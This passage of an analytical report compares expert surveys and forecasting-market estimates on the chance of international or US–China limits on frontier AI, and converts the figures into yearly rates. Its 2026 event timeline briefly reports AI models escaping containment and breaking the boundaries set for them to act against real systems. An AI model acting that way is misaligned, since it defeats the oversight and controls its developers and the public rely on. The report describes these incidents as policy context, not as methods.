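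One respondent wrote that "competition between companies and countries means we build superintelligence", which suggests that they thought a successful pause was unlikely. Another wanted to prepare for a crisis short of catastrophe, so that society would respond well if one came. This respondent seems to have thought, like many of CFR's respondents, that an accident could change what governments do, but gave no probability for either the accident or the response.

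### The Rethink Priorities and GovAI surveys

In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 replied. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, commissioned the survey, so the main question was how respondents would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single project.

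Rethink Priorities keeps the ratings in a separate folder and sets conditions on sharing its contents. Even a very high rating for an international agreement would show a preference, not a forecast. Someone might also expect a treaty but oppose funding because they think governments would negotiate it with or without the money.

Respondents also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity "could plausibly manage" the arrival of very powerful AI with good long-term results. Those who named an international agreement presumably thought it plausible, but "plausible" is as vague as "unlikely".

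*Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* closed just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One of the people who ran it later commented on the Alignment Forum copy that events since then had opened several "policy windows" and readers might now notice odd omissions.

GovAI's survey followed in spring 2023. *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reports that 51 of 92 invited experts from AI companies, universities and civil society responded. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about what "AGI labs", the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, should do. All but one of the statements had majority agreement.

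No statement in the GovAI survey mentioned a treaty. One said that labs should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected", and it ranked 16th by average agreement. Such a pause would involve one company, which might judge for itself whether the condition was met. In June 2025, Metaculus users gave a 2.5% chance that a leading lab would announce a pause that year. This forecast is compatible with the experts' view that labs should pause in those circumstances, since a lab might not detect dangerous capabilities, or might detect them and not pause.

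The statements that most resemble what an international limit would require came near the bottom of the list:

| What labs should do | Rank out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Increase the computing power of their largest training runs only gradually | 41 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 43 |
| Notify a government body before deploying powerful models | 46 |
| Avoid deploying models much more capable than any existing ones | 49 |

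Even these had more support than opposition on average. The experts agreed most strongly on testing and risk assessment, which companies can do without government involvement.

Experts' preferences are also a poor predictor of what will happen. The experts surveyed in 2023 supported dozens of other measures more strongly than notifying governments, but by June 2026 the US government was involved in releases by both OpenAI and Anthropic.

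### Later surveys of risks and research priorities

Newer surveys are larger and measure harm more precisely, but they leave the same gap. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 international experts about 24 kinds of risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One was "competitive dynamics", a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. The experts put the chance that this would cause a catastrophe (for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years at 16.6% if governments and organisations carried on as before.

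Saeri and colleagues also asked experts about a world with "pragmatic mitigations". In that scenario, only five risks still had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and competitive dynamics was not one of them. The experts therefore thought action would make racing considerably less dangerous. But they were told to assume that the mitigations happened, so their answers don't measure how likely anyone is to act. The mitigations could also be national or voluntary rather than international.

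Other researchers have surveyed experts on different questions. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked which research on AI reliability and security deserved priority. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined experts' disagreements about risk.

The CFR and IST surveys had few or no respondents in China, and the European panel could not make up for this. Asking American and Chinese experts the same question about a treaty would show whether each side expects the other to refuse it.

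### Working for an agreement without expecting one

Researchers often make the same distinction between value and likelihood in their own writing. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three strategies and rates one of them, a global moratorium, as the least viable. It also says that a moratorium might be necessary if powerful AI arrives extremely soon, or if alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, proves very hard. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues, in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, rate nine broad strategies separately for feasibility and effect on the main risks. Both papers report the judgements of a few authors rather than survey results.

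Much research on agreements does not address how likely they are. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026), for example, assumes that the NATO countries and China have already signed a limit on training compute, and works out when they should relax it. That is a sensible way to prepare for negotiations, but many such papers would not make negotiations more likely to succeed.

Someone might spend a career working for an agreement they do not expect, because even a small increase in its chance could prevent many deaths in expectation. Suppose an agreement would cut the chance of human extinction from 25% to 15%, and a campaign would raise the chance of an agreement from 3% to 5%, leaving a 95% chance of failure. The campaign would lower the risk of extinction by 0.2 percentage points (2% of 10 points), which is equivalent to saving 16 million lives on average in a world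 of eight billion people.

We cannot infer from a person's job that they think international limits are likely. The summit's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 25%, and respondents who hold such views have reason to pursue limits even if they think them unlikely.

### Asking advocates for forecasts

If organisers asked the field for a probability, many respondents would be judging whether their own work will succeed. The choice of whom to invite already affects the answers. After the summit survey, one commenter estimated that the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another named groups with different outlooks, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. If more of the campaigners had taken part, a pause might have ranked near the top of the survey's priorities.

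*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much survey results can depend on who responds. Before an event at Harvard, the median audience member put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from AI at 40 to 60%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Differences in wording and answer format, along with two years of AI progress, explain some of the gap, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are also likely to be unusually worried.

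Advocates do know more about some things. Someone who advises diplomats may know which governments support a draft, what they object to and whether a minister is about to change position. This should help most with events a few months away, such as whether a declaration will gain enough signatures, and it helps less with a treaty in 2035, which depends on elections, accidents and technology that no one has inside knowledge of. Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* cites a warning from the organisers of a large survey of AI experts that their respondents "are not accurate forecasters" across the range of questions.

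Wishful thinking could raise advocates' estimates, but so could selection, even if everyone estimates honestly. Suppose 100 researchers estimate the chance of a treaty whose true chance is 10%. Half say 5% and half say 15%, so their average is right. If only the second half go on to work on the treaty, a survey of treaty specialists will give 15%, which is one and a half times the true chance.

Discouragement after years of failed talks can instead lower estimates of the chance of an agreement. Some advocates may also deliberately skew their answers, giving a high figure to make an agreement look achievable or a low one to alarm their funders. An anonymous survey reduces the incentive to do this but doesn't remove it, because the group's average is still published.

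Not everyone in AI governance wants to prioritize a treaty. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the present political climate does not suit ambitious global coordination and that the United States should concentrate on domestic governance. It accepts that diplomacy is prudent and that narrow opportunities for international cooperation may arise. Supporters of this position could have an interest in low forecasts for international limits, just as treaty campaigners could have an interest in high ones.

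Organisers could measure some of this bias by asking each respondent whether they work towards an agreement, then asking for probabilities of several events due within a year as well as of a binding limit by 2035. If the advocates forecast the early events more accurately than superforecasters, their long-range forecasts would deserve more weight. If their early forecasts were consistently too high, readers could adjust for that. The LEAP panel already includes policy researchers and superforecasters who could answer the same questions.

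## How far the groups differ on comparable questions

No two of the groups have answered the same question about an international limit. The closest to a fair comparison is LEAP's question about a government restricting a release, to which experts and superforecasters both answered 50% by 2030. Most of the gaps between groups on other questions come from differences in what they forecast, how far ahead they looked and when they answered.

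### The results side by side

In the table, "yes" marks a probability with a deadline, and "no" marks a rating, score or preference, which can't be converted into a probability. Readers can compare the probabilities with each other if they adjust for the time covered and remember that the events differ. The row on autonomous weapons comes from Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021).

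| Group | Sample | Asked | Event | Deadline | Kind of answer | Result | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR members and partners | Up to 243 | 30 April–16 June 2026 | Binding treaty on frontier AI in force, with verification | 2035 | Verbal rating | Not published | No |
| CFR members and partners | 362 | 30 April–16 June 2026 | Coherence of AI governance | 2035 | Score, 0–100 | Median 29 | No |
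| US security practitioners (IST) | 111 | 30 April–15 July 2026 | US should pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons | None | Preference | 61% agree | No |
| European AI governance experts | 22 | Spring 2024 | Robust instruments for governing AI globally | 2030 | Score, 1–5 | 6 of 22 say likely | No |
| LEAP experts | Not stated | 19 May–10 June 2026 | US, Britain or EU restricts a release | 2030 | Probability | 50% | Yes |
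| LEAP superforecasters | Not stated | 19 May–10 June 2026 | US, Britain or EU restricts a release | 2030 | Probability | 50% | Yes |
| Metaculus users | 144 | June 2026 | US–China agreement to limit frontier AI | Before 2029 | Probability | 9% | Yes |
| Metaculus users | 86 | July 2026 | New AI safety organisation with three G7 members | Before 2029 | Probability | 35% | Yes |
| Metaculus users | 106 | June 2026 | US restricts computing capacity | Before 2050 | Probability | 39.9% | Yes |
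| Metaculus users | 26 | August 2025 | US and China sign a treaty that controls or monitors AI | Before 2030 | Probability | 26% | Yes |
| Metaculus users | 22 | August 2025 | US and China are parties to such a treaty | 2030 | Probability | 16% | Yes |
| Metaculus users | 48 | October 2025 | US signs a ban on lethal autonomous weapons | Before 2031 | Probability | 5% | Yes |
| Workshop of Pro Forecasters and specialists | 5 or 6 per question | Spring 2023 | US–China treaty on transparency over large training runs | 2030 | Probability | 16% | Yes |
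| Manifold traders | 9 | March 2026 | Enforced international moratorium on frontier AI | End of 2033 | Market price | 23% | Yes |

Seven of the ten comparable rows come from Metaculus users or the workshop Metaculus helped run. None comes from the foreign policy experts or the national security practitioners, so the people who know most about how governments negotiate have given no probability to compare with the forecasters'.

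### Adjusting for different deadlines

A 9% chance before 2029 and a 26% chance before 2030 cover different lengths of time, and so do two forecasts with the same deadline if people made them a year apart. One way to put them on the same footing is to work out the yearly rate that each implies. If the cumulative probability is P<sub>1</sub> at time t<sub>1</sub> and P<sub>2</sub> at a later time t<sub>2</sub>, the rate between the two is

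h = −ln((1 − P<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>1</sub>)) / (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>).

Here 1 − P<sub>1</sub> is the chance that the event has not happened by t<sub>1</sub>, and 1 − P<sub>2</sub> is the same for t<sub>2</sub>. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the event does not happen between t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub>, given that it had not happened by t<sub>1</sub>. The logarithm spreads that chance evenly over the years. The exact chance of the event in any one year is 1 − e<sup>−h</sup>, which is close to h when h is small. A rate of 6.8% means a 6.6% chance in a year.

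In August 2025, Metaculus users forecast a 26% chance of a treaty signed by the United States and China before 2030, a 40% chance before 2035 and a 50% chance before 2040. No such treaty existed at the time, so P<sub>1</sub> starts at zero. With 4.4 years left until the start of 2030, the first rate is −ln(0.74) / 4.4, or about 6.8% a year.

| Period | Cumulative probability | Length | Yearly rate |
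|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to 2030 | 0% to 26% | 4.4 years | 6.8% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 26% to 40% | 5 years | 4.2% |
| 2035 to 2040 | 40% to 50% | 5 years | 3.6% |

Taken literally, the forecasts imply that a signature in any given year of the late 2030s is about half as likely as in a year before 2030, if none has come earlier. The forecasters may have believed, like Helen, that the opportunity will pass.

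But the yearly rate can also fall when nobody expects the opportunity to pass. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the two governments are open to a treaty, and puts the rate at 15% if they are and 1% if they are not. She would give a treaty a 26% chance before 2030, 42% before 2035 and 51% before 2040, almost exactly the Metaculus figures. Her yearly rate falls because each year without a treaty makes her more confident that the governments were never open to one.

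All this is only illustrative, because just 26 forecasters answered. In January 2025, when 19 people had answered, the Metaculus figures implied rates of roughly 9% before 2030, 9% from 2030 to 2035 and 7% after that, so the rate hardly fell before 2035. The pattern among the 26 could therefore be due to a few people who answered later.

The method is more useful for comparing the 26% with the 9% that Metaculus users gave in June 2026 to a US–China limit on frontier AI. At a steady rate of 6.8% a year, the 26% chance of a treaty by 2030 would have dropped to about 22% by June 2026, because ten months had passed without one. Moving the deadline forward to the start of 2029 lowers it to 16%. The remaining seven-point difference must come from the wording of the questions, different forecasters or changes of opinion.

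Long deadlines can also make an event look more likely than it is. The 39.9% probability of American restrictions on computing capacity before 2050 is more than four times the 9% for a US–China limit, but it works out at 2.2% a year, against 3.7% for the US–China limit. It would be odd if the United States were less likely to restrict computing power by itself than to agree a limit with China, although that limit might not be on computing power. The annual rate for American restrictions may rise or fall over the decades, and many of the forecasts behind the 39.9% may be out of date.

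Manifold's 23% probability of an enforced moratorium by the end of 2033 implies about 3.4% a year. That is nearly the same as the rate for any US–China agreement to limit frontier AI, even though an enforced moratorium is much harder to achieve. Because there were only nine traders, the similarity is more likely to reflect noise than optimism.

### Differences in the event

The Metaculus rows in the table show that a question's wording can change forecasts a lot even on a single site, so a gap between two groups' figures for different events doesn't necessarily mean the groups disagree.

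LEAP's 50% is for a decision by one government, so it could be consistent with Metaculus users' lower forecast for a US–China limit. If the rate implied by their 9% stayed the same, that forecast would be about 12% by the start of 2030, or 16% by the end of that year.

CFR has not published the answers to its treaty question, and no Metaculus forecast is directly comparable. In the closest one, Metaculus users in August 2025 gave a 25% chance that the United States and China would both be parties to a treaty by 2035. That treaty would count even without inspectors, whereas CFR's must have verification or enforcement but could exclude both countries. If CFR's respondents turned out to be more optimistic than Metaculus users, they might have been thinking of a treaty among smaller countries.

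The widest gap in the table is between a preference and a forecast. Among security practitioners, 61% wanted arms control for AI-enabled weapons, while Metaculus users gave a 5% chance that the United States would sign a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The questions also differ in scope, because a ban is only one kind of arms control.

### Differences in the sample

To isolate the effect of who answers, organisers have to ask several groups the same questions at the same time, as LEAP does. This table gives the year by which the median respondent saw an even chance of each event. The forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is conditional on its arriving before 2100.

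| LEAP forecast, spring 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A government restricts a release by 2030 | 50% | 50% | Not stated |
| AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in one event by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 2050 | 2047 | Not stated |
| AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

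Experts and superforecasters gave similar answers to all four questions, while the public differed from both wherever the Forecasting Research Institute reports the public's answer. Experts and superforecasters also agreed on the timing of a major harmful event. Assuming one happens by 2050, both groups gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Their agreement on government action is therefore less likely to be a coincidence, since both groups seem to expect much the same future.

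The track records of superforecasters and subject experts give little reason to prefer either group. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 of them about long-term risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had performed about equally well overall.

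The professions in LEAP gave similar forecasts of AI progress, but individuals within each profession differed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues found that roughly half the variation in LEAP experts' forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's own forecast, and the other half from disagreement between experts. With that much disagreement, two panels of 20 people from the same profession could easily have medians ten points apart by chance.

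That is a good reason for caution about the one case in which two groups forecast similar US–China treaties. In spring 2023, the workshop participants gave a 16% chance to a treaty on transparency over training runs, signed by 2030. At a steady rate, that would have left a chance of about 11% for the period after August 2025, when Metaculus users gave a 26% chance to a treaty that controls or monitors AI. The Metaculus figure is more than twice as high, but that question covered more kinds of treaty, and the workshop's median came from only five or six people.

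Recruitment probably does explain part of one other gap, the difference in when the groups expect advanced AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 63% of IST's security practitioners expected systems resembling AGI by 2032 and 80% by 2035. The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AI able to do most jobs, while LEAP's experts gave 2050. Both IST's sample and the safety leaders included unusually many people who work on AI risk.

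The definitions differ too. LEAP's definition required AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Someone who expects a very capable but patchy and expensive system in 2032 could give IST an early date and LEAP a late one. People who expect AGI in 2032 think governments have much less time to agree on international limits than people who expect it later.

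### What happened after the surveys closed

LEAP's wave closed on 10 June, CFR's survey on 16 June and IST's on 15 July. These dates are close together, but a good deal happened while the surveys were open. In May, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States and China would establish a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. In June, President Trump signed an order for a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes both. People who answered the CFR or IST survey at the end of April did not know about either development.

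Much more followed in the second half of the year:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic reports on three incidents during its cybersecurity tests |
| 4 August | Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a report on an incident of its own |
| 6 August | *Wired* reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot escaped containment |
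| 25 September | The White House announces a US–China dialogue and incident channel after Xi's visit |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress in the midterm elections |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

In the summer's incidents, AI models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier companies then signed a letter warning that AI capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. A congressional subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and several state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. A press release from the Institute for Security and Technology quotes a speaker who was sure that the incidents would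 have influenced the survey's results.

More than 70% of CFR's respondents already thought a serious accident would lead to more coherent governance, which indicates the direction in which they would revise their forecasts. Some might not consider the summer's incidents serious enough, though, and none said how much they would raise their estimate of the chance of a treaty.

The diplomacy that followed gives less reason to raise it. Before Xi's visit, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The visit produced "no major breakthroughs", according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen agreement on military decisions will work.

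The accord and the elections affect the prospects for national restrictions more than for international ones. *What's In A Name?* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. Like the companies' informal cooperation in June, the accord could make a formal restriction of the kind LEAP asked about less likely, while the midterms could make one more likely. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. A treaty would be harder to secure, because the president has to negotiate it and two-thirds of the Senate has to approve it.

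No one appears to have given an updated probability for a treaty or a limit since these events. The October Polymarket price for an Anthropic pause came after the incidents, but it concerned only one company. The only other forecasts are written judgements from September, just before Xi's visit. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that cooperation on the worst dangers might be possible. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in the Center for European Policy Analysis article *AI Safety*, told readers to expect little agreement. Both judgements were roughly right about that meeting, but neither included a probability for the years after it.

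Even without any news, the 9% chance that Metaculus users gave a US–China limit before 2029 should have fallen by early December 2026, because less time remained. At an unchanged rate of 3.7% a year, it would be about 7% by then. If users still gave 9% in December, they would be treating a limit as more likely in each remaining year than they had before.

Experts may also be slow to change their minds. When LEAP repeated its question about AI's impact on society nine months later, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer on the ten-point scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That question was about 2040, however, and a run of security incidents might have a larger effect on forecasts of what governments will do in the next few years.

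### Which differences remain

The clearest remaining difference is between the public and the other two LEAP groups. On the same question with the same deadline, the public's median for a harmful AI event by 2050 was 27 points below the experts' and 35 points below the superforecasters'. This gap concerns the danger itself, so it doesn't show that the public also sees government action as less likely. People who expect less harm may still expect politicians to intervene.

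The evidence doesn't establish any difference between groups in their views on international limits. CFR's coherence scores, the European experts' ratings and the Metaculus forecast of a US–China limit all suggest doubt about such limits, but they can't show which group is the most doubtful.

LEAP's forecast of 50% for a national restriction by 2030 is much higher than the 12 to 16% implied for a US–China limit, probably more because the events differ than because different people made the forecasts. Metaculus users also thought a domestic measure was more likely than the US–China limit. Their 25% forecast for mandatory American safety checks on AI models works out at nearly 9% a year, compared with 3.7% a year for the limit, though the two forecasts were made eight months apart.

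## The assumptions that separate high estimates from low ones

Two forecasters who know the same facts can differ by a factor of ten on the probability of an international limit on AI without either holding an extreme view. A limit requires several things to happen, so a forecaster who is slightly more doubtful about each will be much more doubtful that all of them will happen.

### How moderate disagreements multiply

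Suppose that a limit requires the US government to want one, the Chinese government to want one too, and the two to conclude a verified deal in time to matter. Here are the answers of two invented forecasters:

| Step | Hopeful forecaster | Doubtful forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The United States is willing | 60% | 30% |
| China is willing, given that the United States is | 50% | 30% |
| They reach a verified deal in time, given that both are willing | 30% | 10% |
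| All three | 9% | 0.9% |

The last row is the product of the other three (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.09). The forecasters never differ by more than 30 percentage points on a single step, yet one thinks a limit is ten times as likely as the other does. Their largest proportional difference is on the verified deal. If the doubtful forecaster adopted the other's estimate for that step alone, her answer would triple to 2.7%.

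This method can also produce estimates that are too low. The chance given to each step has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, since China, for example, may be much more willing to accept a limit if the United States has already offered one. A forecaster who forgets this will get too low an answer. Adding steps can also make the answer too low, since ten steps at 80% each leave only an 11% chance. The table covers only one route to a limit, so the total chance must also include other routes.

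Metaculus users also gave 9% for a US–China limit before 2029, but the match is a coincidence. None of the surveys asked for a chain of estimates like this one. For two of the assumptions below, forecasters have given conditional probabilities for a national limit. For the rest, the effect on estimates of an international limit mostly has to be inferred.

### How soon very capable AI arrives

IST's security practitioners gave a median date of 2032 for AGI and LEAP's experts gave 2050, but LEAP's definition was stricter because it included tests of performance and cost. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked the practitioners about "AGI-like" systems with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains.

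LEAP's date is also later than it looks, because it is conditional on most panellists agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. If they do agree, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts see a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who holds all these median views would put the overall chance by 2050 at 40% (80% × 50%), and it would not reach 50% until about 2057.

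Expecting AGI early tends to raise estimates of an international limit by 2035 and lower estimates of a limit that comes before AGI. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2032 sees a reason for governments to act by 2035 that one who expects it in 2050 doesn't, because they would face the danger sooner. But governments would also have less time to agree before the systems they wanted to prevent existed. If the yearly rate of 3.7% implied by the Metaculus forecast for a US–China limit stayed the same, the chance of a limit would be about 20% by the end of 2032 and 59% by the end of 2050.

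The median expert in LEAP put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists agreed in their rationales that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

Some evidence points the other way. Metaculus users thought American restrictions on computing power were twice as likely if AI matches human intelligence by 2040 as if it doesn't, although those restrictions would be national. Neither IST's report nor the institute's posts on LEAP compared when people expect AGI with their views on agreements.

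There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these dates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of what five kinds of expert expect, finds that every group has moved its dates earlier in recent years and that none seems especially reliable. LEAP's forecasts on a related question already look too late. In April and May 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. If LEAP's dates are wrong, they are more likely to be too late than too early.

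Governments may not wait for AGI to act. The US government intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 because of the models' cybersecurity capabilities, a concern that did not depend on any view about AGI. Some of IST's practitioners rejected AGI altogether as a guide to policy. If they are right, forecasters should ask when AI will become dangerous in particular fields, and in some it may already be dangerous.

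### Whether harm comes first and moves governments

Helen, the invented arms control veteran, thinks only a serious accident could bring about a US–Chinese limit. She therefore has to estimate both the chance of such an accident and the chance that the two governments respond with a limit.

LEAP's forecasts of a major harmful event give an estimate of the chance of an accident. Experts put the probability of such an event by 2050 at 62%, and superforecasters put it at 70%. Half of each probability falls by 2035, which gives about 31% for experts and 35% for superforecasters.

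If Helen accepts the experts' 31%, her 10% chance of a limit by the end of 2035 implies roughly a one-in-three chance that the two governments would respond to such an event with a limit (10% ÷ 31%). A colleague who agrees with her about accidents but puts the chance of that response at one in twenty would estimate a 1.6% chance of a limit. The four-point gap between experts and superforecasters matters far less than disagreement about what governments would do after such an event.

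That depends partly on the kind of harm. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. If an AI error shut down a hospital network and 60 patients died, this would pass LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths, but the government might respond with new rules for hospitals. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would make a much stronger case for limits on training.

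Most of CFR's respondents expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent, but only the small 2023 Metaculus workshop estimated the size of a similar effect. Its participants thought a catastrophe would triple the chance of compute restrictions, though these were again national rather than international.

The security incidents of summer 2026 were followed in September by a US–China reporting channel that doesn't restrict what either country builds, which is a reason to doubt that harm leads to limits. But the incidents were far below LEAP's threshold, so a supporter of Helen's view can reply that they were too small to test it.

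There may also be no clear warning of the danger. IST's practitioners were split on whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also report that respondents think no institution has a procedure for acting on a warning sign.

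A government can evidently restrict its own AI companies because it expects harm, even if none has occurred yet. The US government held up GPT-5.6, and OECD's *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, classes the case as a "hazard", meaning that harm was plausible but had not occurred. It is much less certain that two rival governments would accept a treaty on the same basis.

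### A shared danger or a race

If the United States were willing to agree to international limits on AI, China's willingness would depend on what each government fears most. The table below gives invented scores for how good each outcome is for one of the two governments (higher is better).

| Outcome | If it mainly fears AI itself | If it mainly fears losing |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept a limit | 4 | 3 |
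| It races while the other holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

The two columns differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. A government that mainly fears AI itself will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same (4 against 3). A government that mainly fears losing does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0). Two governments of the first kind need reassurance, which inspections can provide, but two of the second kind need a penalty large enough to make cheating worse than complying, which is much harder to arrange.

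Someone who thinks the left-hand column describes both governments can point to Chinese and American statements. The article republished by GCSP argues that the two countries agree on the gravest risks, and that their strongest common ground is testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities before public release. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The centre wants the two countries to develop and govern AI together. It is one of the few Chinese voices in this debate, and the surveys include almost no Chinese respondents.

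The race view has at least as much support. CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that competition between the two countries will intensify, and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers, takes that competition as its starting point. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, is blunter. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", a belief that belongs in the right-hand column.

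The strongest objection to the hopeful view is that the two governments may share a fear that doesn't require them to limit their own AI development. Both would like to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, and they can cooperate on that while each keeps building the most powerful systems it can. An agreement of this kind would restrict third parties more than the two governments themselves.

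Governments' fears can change. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and argues that fear on that scale made states accept inspections they would otherwise have found expensive or intrusive. He assumes that states willing to negotiate an AI limit would be similarly afraid of AI. That assumption is reasonable for designing an agreement, but a forecaster can't take it for granted, because a large part of her task is to predict whether governments will become that afraid.

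No published survey result shows whether people's views of the US–China rivalry are related to how likely they think a treaty is. CFR could check this with a simple cross-tabulation, because it asked the same people how likely a verified treaty was and whether AI was making US–China relations more or less stable.

### How many developers a limit would have to cover

CFR's respondents split almost evenly on whether frontier AI will stay concentrated among a few developers, which matters for enforcement. If each developer independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 86% with three developers and 21% with thirty. One violation may be enough to make the others stop complying.

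People who expect training to keep getting more expensive should therefore give higher estimates than people who expect cheaper methods, all else equal, because few organisations could afford such training and large data centres are hard to hide. Methods that need less computing power would especially weaken a compute cap. If the computing power needed to train a given system halved every year, a system that took 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 2027 would take about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2032, well under a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>. Finke accepts that a cap would slow development without stopping it, since algorithms and training data would keep improving.

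Concentration can also disappear quickly. In the scenario Finke considers, a state outside the agreement gets enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months. He therefore recommends that members be allowed to leave on four months' notice, so they can keep ahead of a newcomer. Such a short notice period makes an agreement easier to sign but also less valuable.

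Having only a few frontier developers may make an international limit more likely if governments are willing to accept one, but it may also make them less willing. If only American and Chinese companies can build frontier systems, the two states that have to accept the limit are also the two with the most to lose from it. Thirty developers in fifteen countries would be harder to police, but no single government would feel that it was giving up a commanding lead.

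This is also an inference, because CFR asked its respondents about both concentration and a treaty, but Brandt and Segal don't report how answers on one relate to answers on the other.

### Whether anyone can verify compliance

In the multiplication example, the two forecasters disagreed most about the chance of a verified deal. Some of IST's respondents doubted that anyone could enforce an arms control agreement on AI-enabled weapons. A limit on training raises related problems, because a government would have to show its rivals what its most valuable computers were doing without revealing designs or military secrets.

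The hopeful answer relies on hardware. Finke mentions proposals for signatories to jointly hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. If engineers can build this and governments will install it, cheating becomes difficult and trust matters less, but he doesn't assume it will exist. In his more pessimistic case, a great power keeps its word mainly because breaking it would damage its reputation. He notes that reputation is worth most if countries with and without advanced AI keep trading with each other, which is uncertain.

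Even well-meaning signatories could disagree about the evidence. Finke points out that a condition for relaxing the limit may be clear on paper and still require proof that every signatory trusts. Conditions such as "safety research has made enough progress" matter most and are the hardest to prove.

The nuclear precedents are less helpful than people often suppose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only the states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to let inspectors into each other's missile sites in 1987, in a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Reaching that agreement took four decades of rivalry and a reforming Soviet leader. A frontier AI agreement would resemble the 1987 treaty more closely, because the two leading powers would need to open their own facilities from the start.

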